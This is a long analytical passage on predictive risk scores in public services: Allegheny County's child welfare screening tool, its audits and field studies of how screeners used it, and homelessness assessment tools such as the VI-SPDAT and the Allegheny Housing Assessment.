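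Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only", but the table does not support the word "only". Among children who are not Black, the odds ratio is slightly higher for cancer than for abusive injury. This could be chance, because cancer is rare and the interval is wide. If it is not chance, some of the apparent link between scores and injuries in that group does not reflect danger at home.

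Supporters of the tool see the hospital evidence as the most important result. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary broadly favorable to these tools, notes that the developers wanted to predict harm and used foster care only as a proxy for it. It cites a 2020 study by the developers in which 2.0 of every 100 children in the highest-scoring 5% had an abuse-related injury, compared with 0.2 of every 100 in the lowest-scoring half. This tenfold difference looks much larger than an odds ratio of 1.46, partly because the comparison leaves out everyone in between. A screener deciding about a family that scores 14 gets less help from the tool than the tenfold figure suggests.

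The hospital check is good evidence that the scores predict more than the agency's habits, and few other tools in this field have passed a comparable test. But the check cannot rule out label bias. Medical spending also rises with illness among both Black and white patients, yet using it to rank patients in the care management program produced unfair results. To test for the same problem here, the developers would have had to compare injury rates for Black children and other children with the same score.

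The odds ratios do not provide that comparison. They are lower for Black children, so a high-risk flag is a weaker predictor of injury for them, but this has two possible explanations that call for opposite corrections. The Black children whom the tool flagged may have been injured less often than other flagged children, which would mean that it flagged too many Black families. Or the Black children whom it did not flag may have been injured more often than other unflagged children, which would mean that it missed some who were in danger.

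Hospital records also miss much of the neglect that most reports scored by the tool are about, because a child who is hungry or often left alone may never need emergency care. Medical data are an imprecise measure even of the harm that doctors do see. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of using such claims to identify abuse and neglect, found that models based only on claims had low to moderate accuracy.

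The developers also compared the scores with deaths and critical injuries. They could calculate removal scores for 18 of the calls that came more than 50 days before such an event, and half of these calls scored 15 or higher. Across all reports, a ten-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of removal was associated with an increase of about 50% in the chance of a death or critical injury, from a base of one in a thousand. The score is therefore somewhat predictive of the worst outcomes, but many of the families involved would not have stood out.

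### The outside audit

In 2021, the county gave researchers working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) most of what they needed to reconstruct the tool: records similar to the training data, the weights that several versions of the model gave to each input, and three months of scores from early 2021. Their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, focuses on an updated form of version 2. It examines how different choices in a series of seemingly technical design decisions would have affected families, but does not try to establish whether the tool is fair.

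One design decision the audit examined was showing a single score for the whole household. The audit describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Although the call is about the 5-year-old, the county's rules classify the whole family as high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score.

Using the highest score among a family's children pushes scores upward. Scores of 18 to 20 are designed to cover about 15% of individual children. If siblings' scores were unrelated, there would be a 39% chance that at least one child in a family of three children scored that high. Siblings share parents and records, so the real effect is smaller, but the developers still found that 24% of reports met their high-risk definition.

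The effect also differed by race. When the auditors scored children individually, similar percentages of Black and other families received each score except 1 and 20. When they applied the household rule, 33% of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the gap. These figures come from reports made before the tool existed, so the ACLU of Florida says only that the household rule "could have" produced unequal outcomes.

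Using the highest score among the children in a report is defensible, because staff have to assess every child, whoever the caller was worried about, and a visit is justified if any of them is in danger. But this reasoning assumes that each child's score measures the danger to that child. A 15-year-old's score can rise because of their own juvenile probation record, which may have little bearing on the safety of a 5-year-old sibling.

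The household rule also makes the published accuracy figures less informative. The developers tested whether each child's score predicted that child's removal, but screeners act on one score per household. When the auditors tested the scores as the county uses them, accuracy was sometimes lower and false alarms more common. They also measured how well the tool ranks children from different racial groups against each other, which separate accuracy figures for each group do not show. The tool performed significantly worse for Black families on this measure.

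The auditors then examined the inputs, some of which record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Families cannot change these entries. In the county's data, 65% of Black households had someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of other households, and 27% had someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of others.

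Retraining the model without any of these "ever in" records lowered its AUROC only from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on AUROC and reduced the share of affected families labeled high-risk by more than 10%. The auditors conclude that keeping such records is a policy choice, because the model is about as accurate without them.

That conclusion is sound but limited, because the auditors, like the developers, measured accuracy by how well the model predicted removal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem suggests that the records could be more harmful than the AUROC indicates if they are more closely related to removal than to danger, and more useful if the reverse is true. Repeating the hospital check with the retrained model would help settle the question. Dropping the records would not have narrowed the racial gap much either. Among reports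 that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the "ever in" records, the gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

The audit also looked at data on mental health and addiction services, which can reveal a disability. It found that people with otherwise identical inputs scored up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had a record of using such services. The data come from public agencies, so a parent who sees a private therapist is unlikely to have a record.

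### The county's replies

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county did defend its data against similar criticism after civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department began asking about possible discrimination against parents with disabilities. In an Associated Press story carried by WESA, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), it said that disability data, when included, were "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need additional support. It also said it had updated the tool several times and had sometimes removed such data.

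This reply relies on the label the critics object to. If caseworkers are quicker to remove children from parents with a mental illness, mental illness will predict removal whether or not those children are in more danger. Putnam-Hornstein made a better argument in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. Screeners could still consider these factors if the software left them out.

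The county also stresses that staff make the decisions and can overrule the tool. In 2022, it dismissed as "hypothetical" a Carnegie Mellon University study of the racial disparities that would have resulted if staff had automatically followed the scores, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. That April, it also told the researchers that the identification numbers in their data contained errors and that its own analysts used a different dataset. The researchers agreed on new procedures with the county and reran their analysis, as they explain in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). Outside researchers may need an agency's help to interpret its records even when they have access to them.

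The software sets some screening decisions by default rather than only advising staff. Under the rules in force in 2024, the default is "screen in" for a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household, and "screen out" for a score of 12 or less with no child under 7. Supervisors' power to change either default is a real safeguard, and the county says they regularly use it.

The county's most persuasive reply is that the alternatives are worse. Before 2016, its staff investigated nearly half of the reports that the tool would have placed in the lowest-risk group and dismissed a quarter of those in the highest. Many other agencies use checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand. In California, researchers compared one such checklist with a model similar to Allegheny's, looking at the 7% of children that each rated most at risk. Of the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care,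 compared with 50.3% of the checklist's group. Confirmed allegations of abuse were also more common in the model's group, at 33.0% against 12.8%.

These comparisons show that the software predicts the agency's later actions better than the older methods did. They are weaker evidence that it identifies danger better, because staff and checklists may respond to threats that never lead to a removal. The county also cites evaluations in which racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after the tool came into use, though those results depend on both the scores and how screeners used them.

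### Tools elsewhere, and Allegheny's in 2026

By 2021, child welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools. Oregon's tool was partly inspired by Allegheny's. The state dropped it in 2022, after the Associated Press reported on possible bias in the Allegheny tool. WESA reported that Oregon did so because of racial equity concerns.

Chile's social development ministry used a score called the Childhood Alert System to decide which children needed intervention. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes an outside audit that found the system relied on direct measures of poverty instead of safety and led to excessive intervention in poor neighborhoods. The ministry rejected the findings.

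A tool can also be ineffective even when no one disputes whether it is biased. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites a study that found that Rapid Safety Feedback, a product from the organization Eckerd, had not reduced later maltreatment.

A newer tool in Colorado changes some of the features that the ACLU's auditors criticized. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that it leaves out data on race, ethnicity and disability and lists a separate score for every child. However, it still displays the household's highest score most prominently, and its label is still removal within two years. The staff knew that the chance of removal did not rise evenly along the 1-to-20 scale, but they seem to have discussed only the scores, not the probabilities. In Allegheny County, fewer than half of the children with a score of 20 were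 later removed, but a 20 is easy to mistake for near certainty when the probability is not discussed.

Allegheny County was still using its tool in October 2026. Version 2 had left out mental health diagnoses because the county's coding of them had changed, but by the time of the ACLU audit the county had moved to a third version, which brought some of them back. It is unclear how the Justice Department's inquiry ended. Robin Frank, a lawyer who filed complaints for several families, told the ABA Journal that it had become a formal investigation in February 2023, but the department would not comment. Frank also said that a caseworker had told one couple, whose baby the agency had taken, that "the machine" had labeled them high-risk. If so, the score had reached someone who, according to the county, should never have seen it.

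Allegheny County's public description of the tool has become less precise. In its 2024 paper, the county says the model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now says the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years" and does not mention removal.

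## Field studies of staff working with a risk score

Allegheny County defends its tool partly by arguing that screeners can overrule a misleading score and that they decide better with a score than without one. Testing these claims requires observing what staff do. In the care management program, doctors could correct the software's choices, yet the hospital enrolled almost the same mix of patients that the scores alone would have produced. Child welfare staff may be better able to correct a score because they hear each new allegation, which the models in these studies mostly do not receive.

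### Comparing decisions before and after

The simplest way to measure a score's effect is to compare decisions made before and after an agency adopted it. But if a new law or a drug epidemic altered the reports in the same months, researchers using this comparison would attribute the resulting change in decisions to the score.

A *difference-in-differences* design adds a comparison group that the score could not have affected. Suppose teams that received a score went from investigating 40% of reports to 34%, while teams without one went from 40% to 38%. The second group's fall of two percentage points is an estimate of how much the first group's rate would have fallen without the score, so the score's estimated effect is the remaining four points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. Researchers can check whether the groups moved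 together in earlier years, but they cannot prove that this would have continued.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared screening decisions made with and without a risk score in a large western county. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in their morning sessions but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-scoring reports and led them to assign more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive track. Access did not change how they handled higher-scoring reports, and the effects were small and faded over time.

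### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

The most detailed study of Allegheny's tool in use is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026). They analyzed 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to accept a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

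Much of this change seems to come from the rule that sends high-scoring reports to investigation unless a supervisor objects. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%, and the reduction appears to have lasted, based on the yearly figures. The overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced but then partly rebounded. Differences between individual screeners also narrowed, which would be expected if the rule restrained those with the largest racial gaps. The smaller gap is therefore better evidence that a score can limit staff discretion than that staff can correct its errors.

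Rittenhouse and colleagues had a comparison group for removals, because state law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations whatever the score. They compared the change in the racial gap for discretionary reports with the change for these mandatory ones. By this measure, the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change. A simple before-and-after comparison gave a similar fall of 1.9 points. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a reduction of 73%, but that figure covers only reports that staff screened in and predates the 2026 analysis.

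A smaller gap can mean that an agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group critical of these tools, objected to an earlier evaluation because the gap had narrowed through more white children having cases opened. The later analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues gives this objection some support. They say their results are consistent with the tool disproportionately adding white families at high risk of removal to the families investigated. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether those children were in danger.

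### Grading decisions by later removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake to find out whether decisions had improved. A false negative was a report that staff screened out even though a child on it entered foster care within six months. A false positive was a report that staff screened in although no child on it entered foster care in that time.

| Share of discretionary reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
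|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| False negatives, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positives, white children | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| False positives, Black children | 42.8% | 41.2% |

All four rates fell, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably improved welfare for both groups. But removal is also the label the tool predicts, so these rates partly evaluate the tool against its own proxy. For example, the agency might wrongly remove a child from a poor but safe family if it investigated. If a screener dismisses the first report and the agency removes the child after another report four months later, the study counts the dismissal as a false negative. If a high score instead prompts an immediate investigation, the agency removes the child sooner and the study counts no false negative, although the child was never in danger.

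Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes agencies remove only children who are being mistreated. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken, so the trend is still informative. Their argument is reasonable if mistaken removals are spread evenly across families. But if they are concentrated among families with a high predicted risk of removal, a tool that sends more of those families to investigation could increase mistaken removals.

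The study also used a second definition of a false positive: a report that staff investigated without confirming any allegation. Under that definition, false positives fell by 18% in both groups. This check is useful because it does not depend on removal, but investigators still decide what to confirm. The tool's developers had rejected such findings as a label.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose in the paper that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county. The county also paid two Stanford University researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to evaluate the tool. Their first evaluation followed the original version for 17 months. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation had limited power to detect effects but suggested that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate, especially for white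 children. The technical report, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), adds that accuracy may have decreased slightly on another measure.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined whether, with the later version of the tool, staff investigated more of the "higher risk" children, whether those investigations led to further action more often, and whether later reports and removals declined. These are sensible measures for an agency to monitor, but they all count decisions or calls in its own records, so a tool that steered staff toward the wrong families could do well on several of them.

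### A randomized trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided both problems in *Better Together?* by using a randomized trial and measuring harm with records the agency does not produce. From November 2020 to March 2022, one of Colorado's largest counties randomly assigned households to have a score available or not. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, covers 4,681 children. When a score was available, teams wrote it down at least 73% of the time.

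Grimon and Mills then counted the children's visits to hospitals anywhere in the state. They excluded the first 30 days after the report because the agency's own involvement might have prompted medical visits during that time.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
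| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

None of the six changes is significant at the 5% level, but all are in the direction of less harm. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*P* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than those who did not. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods also suggested less harm, though the evidence was somewhat weaker in one case.

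The estimates have changed between versions. In January 2025, *Better Together?* estimated that child injuries fell by 29%. Earlier versions also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, but that evidence turned out to depend on a software error. The current estimates still suggest narrower gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but the narrowing could be due to chance.

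Even so, this is the best evidence that a score trained on removals can help protect children. The agency does not control hospital diagnoses, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. Parents might also have made fewer visits because they had become afraid to seek medical care, but the tool did not significantly reduce hospital visits overall. The agency's own records would not have shown the benefit, since the trial found no significant change in repeat reports or removals. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

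Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and high-scoring children were hardly more likely than others to be investigated. But teams with the score chose different children to investigate at a given score level. Among children who were not investigated, those in the group with scores later had less harm in their hospital records. Among those who were investigated, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% of the group with scores and 6% of the control group.

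Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. When teams had a score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Workers may also have considered whether another visit would do any good. In the previous year, caseworkers had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so some of these children may have been at high risk but had little to gain from another investigation.

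Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded teams to think about the family's past. If so, a score trained on a worse label might have helped nearly as much, and the trial would be evidence for prompting staff rather than for predicting removal.

### Unaided staff, assisted staff and the score alone

Before-and-after studies and the Colorado trial compare staff who have a score with staff who do not. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared staff who had a score with the score acting alone, in the Carnegie Mellon study that Allegheny County dismissed as hypothetical. According to an Associated Press story on the Pulitzer Center website, the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children reported, if it had accepted a similar share of calls. Staff decisions produced a smaller racial gap.

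Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Their own study compares the tool in use with the process it replaced, which is more relevant to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool. The two findings are compatible, since staff with a score can have a smaller racial gap than either unaided staff or the score alone. The hypothetical comparison is also useful to an agency considering stricter defaults, which move decisions closer to those the score alone would produce.

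Grimon and Mills made a similar comparison for Colorado, asking what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to guess at outcomes that never occurred, and they made assumptions that favored the algorithm. For example, when staff investigated a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, staff who saw the score did slightly better at preventing harm than the algorithm alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff investigated.

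Decisions made without the scores also had faults. In the control group, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, the rates were comparable. The trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Teams without the scores also screened out some children with the top score of 20 who later came to considerable harm. Average harm among screened-out children with that score was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control-group average when teams worked without the tool, and 0.1 above it when they had the tool. Automatically investigating every child who scored 20 would therefore have added little once teams had the tool.

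### Scores at the investigation stage

Some agencies use risk scores after deciding to investigate. A 14-month randomized evaluation in Northampton County covered referrals of 4,752 children and, for some of those referrals, gave supervisors a score alongside the usual records. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found that access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk. Access also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

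A lower number of later reports is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a lower number of injuries. Placing a child in foster care can reduce reports about the parents even if the home was safe, because the child is no longer there for a neighbor or teacher to worry about. Showing a score at this stage also risks feedback, because the score can influence the removals that are later used to test or retrain the model. Allegheny's rule that investigators should not see the score is partly a protection against this.

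Across many agencies, the average effect may be small. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied tools that 121 counties used during investigations and found about 1% fewer confirmed cases of maltreatment. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. The drop could mean that caseworkers wrongly labeled fewer parents or that they missed more maltreatment, and the count alone doesn't show which.

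### What screeners did with wrong scores

For a time, a technical fault caused Allegheny's tool to miscalculate some inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether people notice a bad score. They found that screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

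The fault affected inputs about a family's earlier contact with the agency. Screeners could look up the correct history in the county's database, according to a summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the fault affected only a small fraction of scores, and that most of the affected scores were close to the correct ones. Still, the result eases the common fear that staff will obey whatever score they see.

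The study is much less reassuring about proxy labels, because it defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Suppose the inputs are correct but the model overstates the danger in families with a record of mental health treatment, because caseworkers have tended to remove children from such families. A screener who checks the database will find the same treatment record the model used, and the high score will look justified.

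*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced Allegheny screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool existed. Senior screeners were also far more likely to send a report to investigation, even at the same score. They did not necessarily judge danger better just because they departed from the scores more often. But as they leave, an agency may lose a source of independent judgment even if the software stays the same.

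### What caseworkers said about the scores

Researchers cannot tell from decisions alone why someone ignored a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool that predicts a child's removal from home within two years. The meetings covered 207 reports, and a random subset of the teams had access to scores. Those teams formed an initial view of the case before looking at the score.

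When a score matched the team's opinion, the team accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless", since a team has to either investigate or not.

Very high and very low scores got more attention, but workers usually discounted them when they contradicted the team's view, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or to particular problems such as alcohol, or that it lacked context the workers had. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts on a child that could have come from abuse or from scratching. Eiermann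 and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

Workers' complaints about the score fell into three groups, concerning old data, particular risk factors and missing context. Some were sound. The model had no information about the current allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score. Other complaints were guesses. Workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this tool did not use them, and some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials. None of the three groups included the concern that removal might be a poor measure of danger.

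These transcripts come from one county and an early period, and workers knew that researchers were recording them. The larger Douglas County trial found only modest effects on decisions, and Grimon and Mills note that it was too small to detect effects on children's outcomes. Their own trial used a similar tool in the same state with better results. One difference is that their teams looked at the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, while the Douglas County teams had already formed an opinion when they saw it. Nobody has tested whether this timing explains the better results, but an agency could do so cheaply.

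### When human review can correct a label

Review works best when staff have information about the target that the label lacks. In the Colorado trial, the score summarized a family's past and the workers had the new allegation, so each provided information the other did not. A caller's description of a fresh bruise is direct evidence of danger, regardless of how the agency handled similar families in the past.

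Staff review is a weak check when the staff share the habits that produced the label. If caseworkers have long treated poverty as a sign of neglect, a model trained on their removal decisions will give poor families high scores, and the same caseworkers will find those scores plausible. In the Douglas County transcripts, teams examined only the scores they disagreed with, which suggests that they would not question these. A reviewer from outside the agency might help, but only if that person had different evidence or assumptions.

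Moderate bias against a group is also hard to see one family at a time. The ACLU's auditors found that a record of mental health or addiction services could raise a score by up to three points. A screener who sees a 17 cannot tell that it would otherwise have been a 14. Only an audit of many families could reveal this error, and the practical remedy is to change the model, because screeners could not reliably correct the scores from memory.

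Staff also need to learn when their decisions were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or dismissed, except in the rare event of a death or near-death. A screener could override misleading scores for years without learning which overrides had protected a child and which had left one in danger.

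## Administrative records from housing and city services

Child welfare screeners hear about a family from someone else. Homelessness programs usually question the people who need help, and city service lines depend on whoever calls about a problem. Both the programs and the service lines learn of a need only if someone tells them, and people differ in how willing they are to do that.

### Points for disclosing problems

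The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. For years the usual instrument was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions released in 2014. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) reports that communities in more than 40 states used it.

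An interviewer asks about housing history, health, drug use, legal trouble and daily life. For single adults, each of 16 topics is worth one point, and age can add another. A score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing program. A score of 4 to 7 leads to rapid rehousing, which is short-term help with rent. A score of 8 or more leads to permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting subsidy with services.

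Some of the points require awkward admissions. To get the point for substance use, a person must say that drinking or drugs got them thrown out of a home or will make it hard to keep one. Admitting to selling prescribed painkillers earns the point for medications. Someone whose truthful answers would score 9 but who doesn't disclose drug use and self-harm scores 7, which falls in the range for short-term help instead of permanent housing.

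Wilkey and colleagues cite interviews in Minnesota in which an assessor said that some questions "even seem incriminating". Another recalled that staff used to advise clients to hide their problems, because programs turned away people who had them. Clients who still do this lose priority.

Little research had examined the reliability of this widely used questionnaire. Wilkey and colleagues summarize work by Brown (2018), which raised doubts about whether scores stay the same when a person repeats the interview or a different interviewer conducts it. The total score somewhat predicted a return to homelessness, but the type of housing a person received predicted it better. Thomas (2019) compared answers with established scales for trauma, addiction and psychiatric symptoms and found only very weak correlations. OrgCode has replied that it meant the questionnaire as a first screen before a fuller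 assessment, and that communities were using it for more than that.

Wilkey and colleagues then looked at race, using assessments from 2014 to 2018 in the areas around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke. Among single adults, 34.9% of white clients scored 8 or more, compared with 31.0% of people of color. The odds ratio in their statistical model was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.85), which means the odds were 24% lower for people of color. They reported this as "32% less likely" because they inverted the ratio. For families, they found no significant difference in the combined data.

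White single adults were more likely to earn the point on eight of the 16 topics, and people of color on three: sleeping outside a shelter, lacking meaningful daily activity and having trouble with self-care. This doesn't prove bias, because the white clients in these places may really have been more vulnerable, and the questionnaire answers can't show whether they were.

### Rescoring the answers in Los Angeles

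USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes a test that used a separate measure. Researchers at the University of Southern California took 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments of 54,543 people in Los Angeles, completed between July 2015 and October 2018, and linked them to county records for the next two years. With an advisory board that included people who had been homeless, they settled on a label they called an adverse event. It meant at least one of the following:

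- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- a psychiatric crisis stay
- a jail booking or probation
- a substance use diagnosis at a county facility
- a death recorded by the medical examiner

The VI-SPDAT had an AUROC of 0.54 for adverse events, barely better than chance. It also missed more of them among Black and Latino clients. The researchers measured this by averaging 1 − *p*, where *p* is predicted risk, over everyone who went on to have an adverse event, E[1 − *p* | *Y* = 1]. The average was 54% for white clients, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients. By this measure, the gap in scores did not just reflect greater need among white clients.

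The researchers next used the records to choose new weights for the answers. A version tuned only for accuracy reached an AUROC of 0.64. Narrowing the racial gaps lowered it to 0.60 and left gaps of 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 for Latino clients. Nine questions were enough for this result, but the board objected that so few left out important signs of addiction and mental illness, so the final tool has 19.

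A model that also used each person's past use of county services reached 0.83. Past records therefore predict later records much better than answers do. Some of the advantage must come from information about health and some from habit, since a person who has used county clinics before is likely to use them again. The label also depends on which services people use. An emergency visit to a private hospital does not count, and a sick person who avoids doctors and police counts as having had no adverse event unless they die. The racial gaps could also look different if the county's records captured one group's problems more fully than another's.

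The board also rewrote many of the questions, hoping clients would answer more openly. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, both groups liked the new version. But the researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so they could not tell whether clients disclosed more. The accuracy figures all come from answers to the old wording, so the weights may need to change if clients answer the new version differently.

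Rice and Young (2025) wrote in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* that the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) had moved to the new tool, though its effect on who gets housing was still unknown. Rice had worked on the redesign. By April 2026, Los Angeles County was teaching staff to use the tool instead of the VI-SPDAT for adults (*Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, 2026). LAHSA reported that HUD announced in June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles system. This threatened the supply of housing that the tool helps to ration.

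OrgCode and its partners announced in December 2020 that they would phase out the VI-SPDAT (National Alliance to End Homelessness, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*, 2022). Finding a successor has been slow. King County, which includes Seattle, dropped the questionnaire in October 2020 and for a time used medical records to find people at high risk from COVID-19. Since April 2023 it has ranked people by how long they say they have been homeless, whether they are fleeing violence and whether they are sleeping outside. In *Coordinated Entry Assessment Pilot Project*, Regan (2026) writes that ranking by length of homelessness relies on self-report and neglects health and pregnancy, among other problems. The county planned to seek final approval for a new two-stage assessment in July 2026.

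### Predicting recorded events in Allegheny County

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which scores most people from records the county already holds instead of their answers to interview questions. Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped lead the work on the county's child welfare tool, led its development. The old interview took about 45 minutes, and former clients worried that it could revive traumatic memories. In 2019, staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households for about 800 housing openings, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

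The original version combined three models, each predicting whether one kind of event would occur in the 12 months after the assessment: a jail booking, a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, or at least four emergency room visits. Each model ranked people from 1 to 20, and the software turned the ranks into points, added them and converted the total to a score from 1 to 10. When a unit opens, it goes to the eligible person or family with the highest score on the waiting list, although staff can discuss a case if the score seems wrong. Eticas (2020), which reviewed the tool for the county, lists contact with substance use services as a fourth label from the tool's development. The original version did not use that label, which would have counted getting treatment as a harm.

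The county calls the events indicators of harm, which is partly right. A night in jail harms a person even if the arrest was unjustified, so a booking is easier to defend as a label here than as a measure of criminality. But each event also requires an institution to act or a person to seek care. Someone with an untreated infection who sleeps out of sight and never goes to a hospital may have none of the three events.

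The pandemic showed how much the score depends on people's contact with institutions. Jail bookings and emergency visits fell in 2020, although homeless people had not become safer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) warned that inputs based on recent contact would also fall, and the county retrained the models that November.

County staff found a larger problem when they rebuilt the tool. Figures in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) show that the score had been almost useless for predicting whether a person would still be homeless.

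| Event within 12 months | Share of assessments | AUROC, old score | AUROC, updated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12.1% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 23.9% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 15.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The updated tool adds a model that predicts homelessness and gives it half the weight. The county reasons that housing programs are especially good at preventing homelessness, so people at high risk of it should gain most from a place in one.

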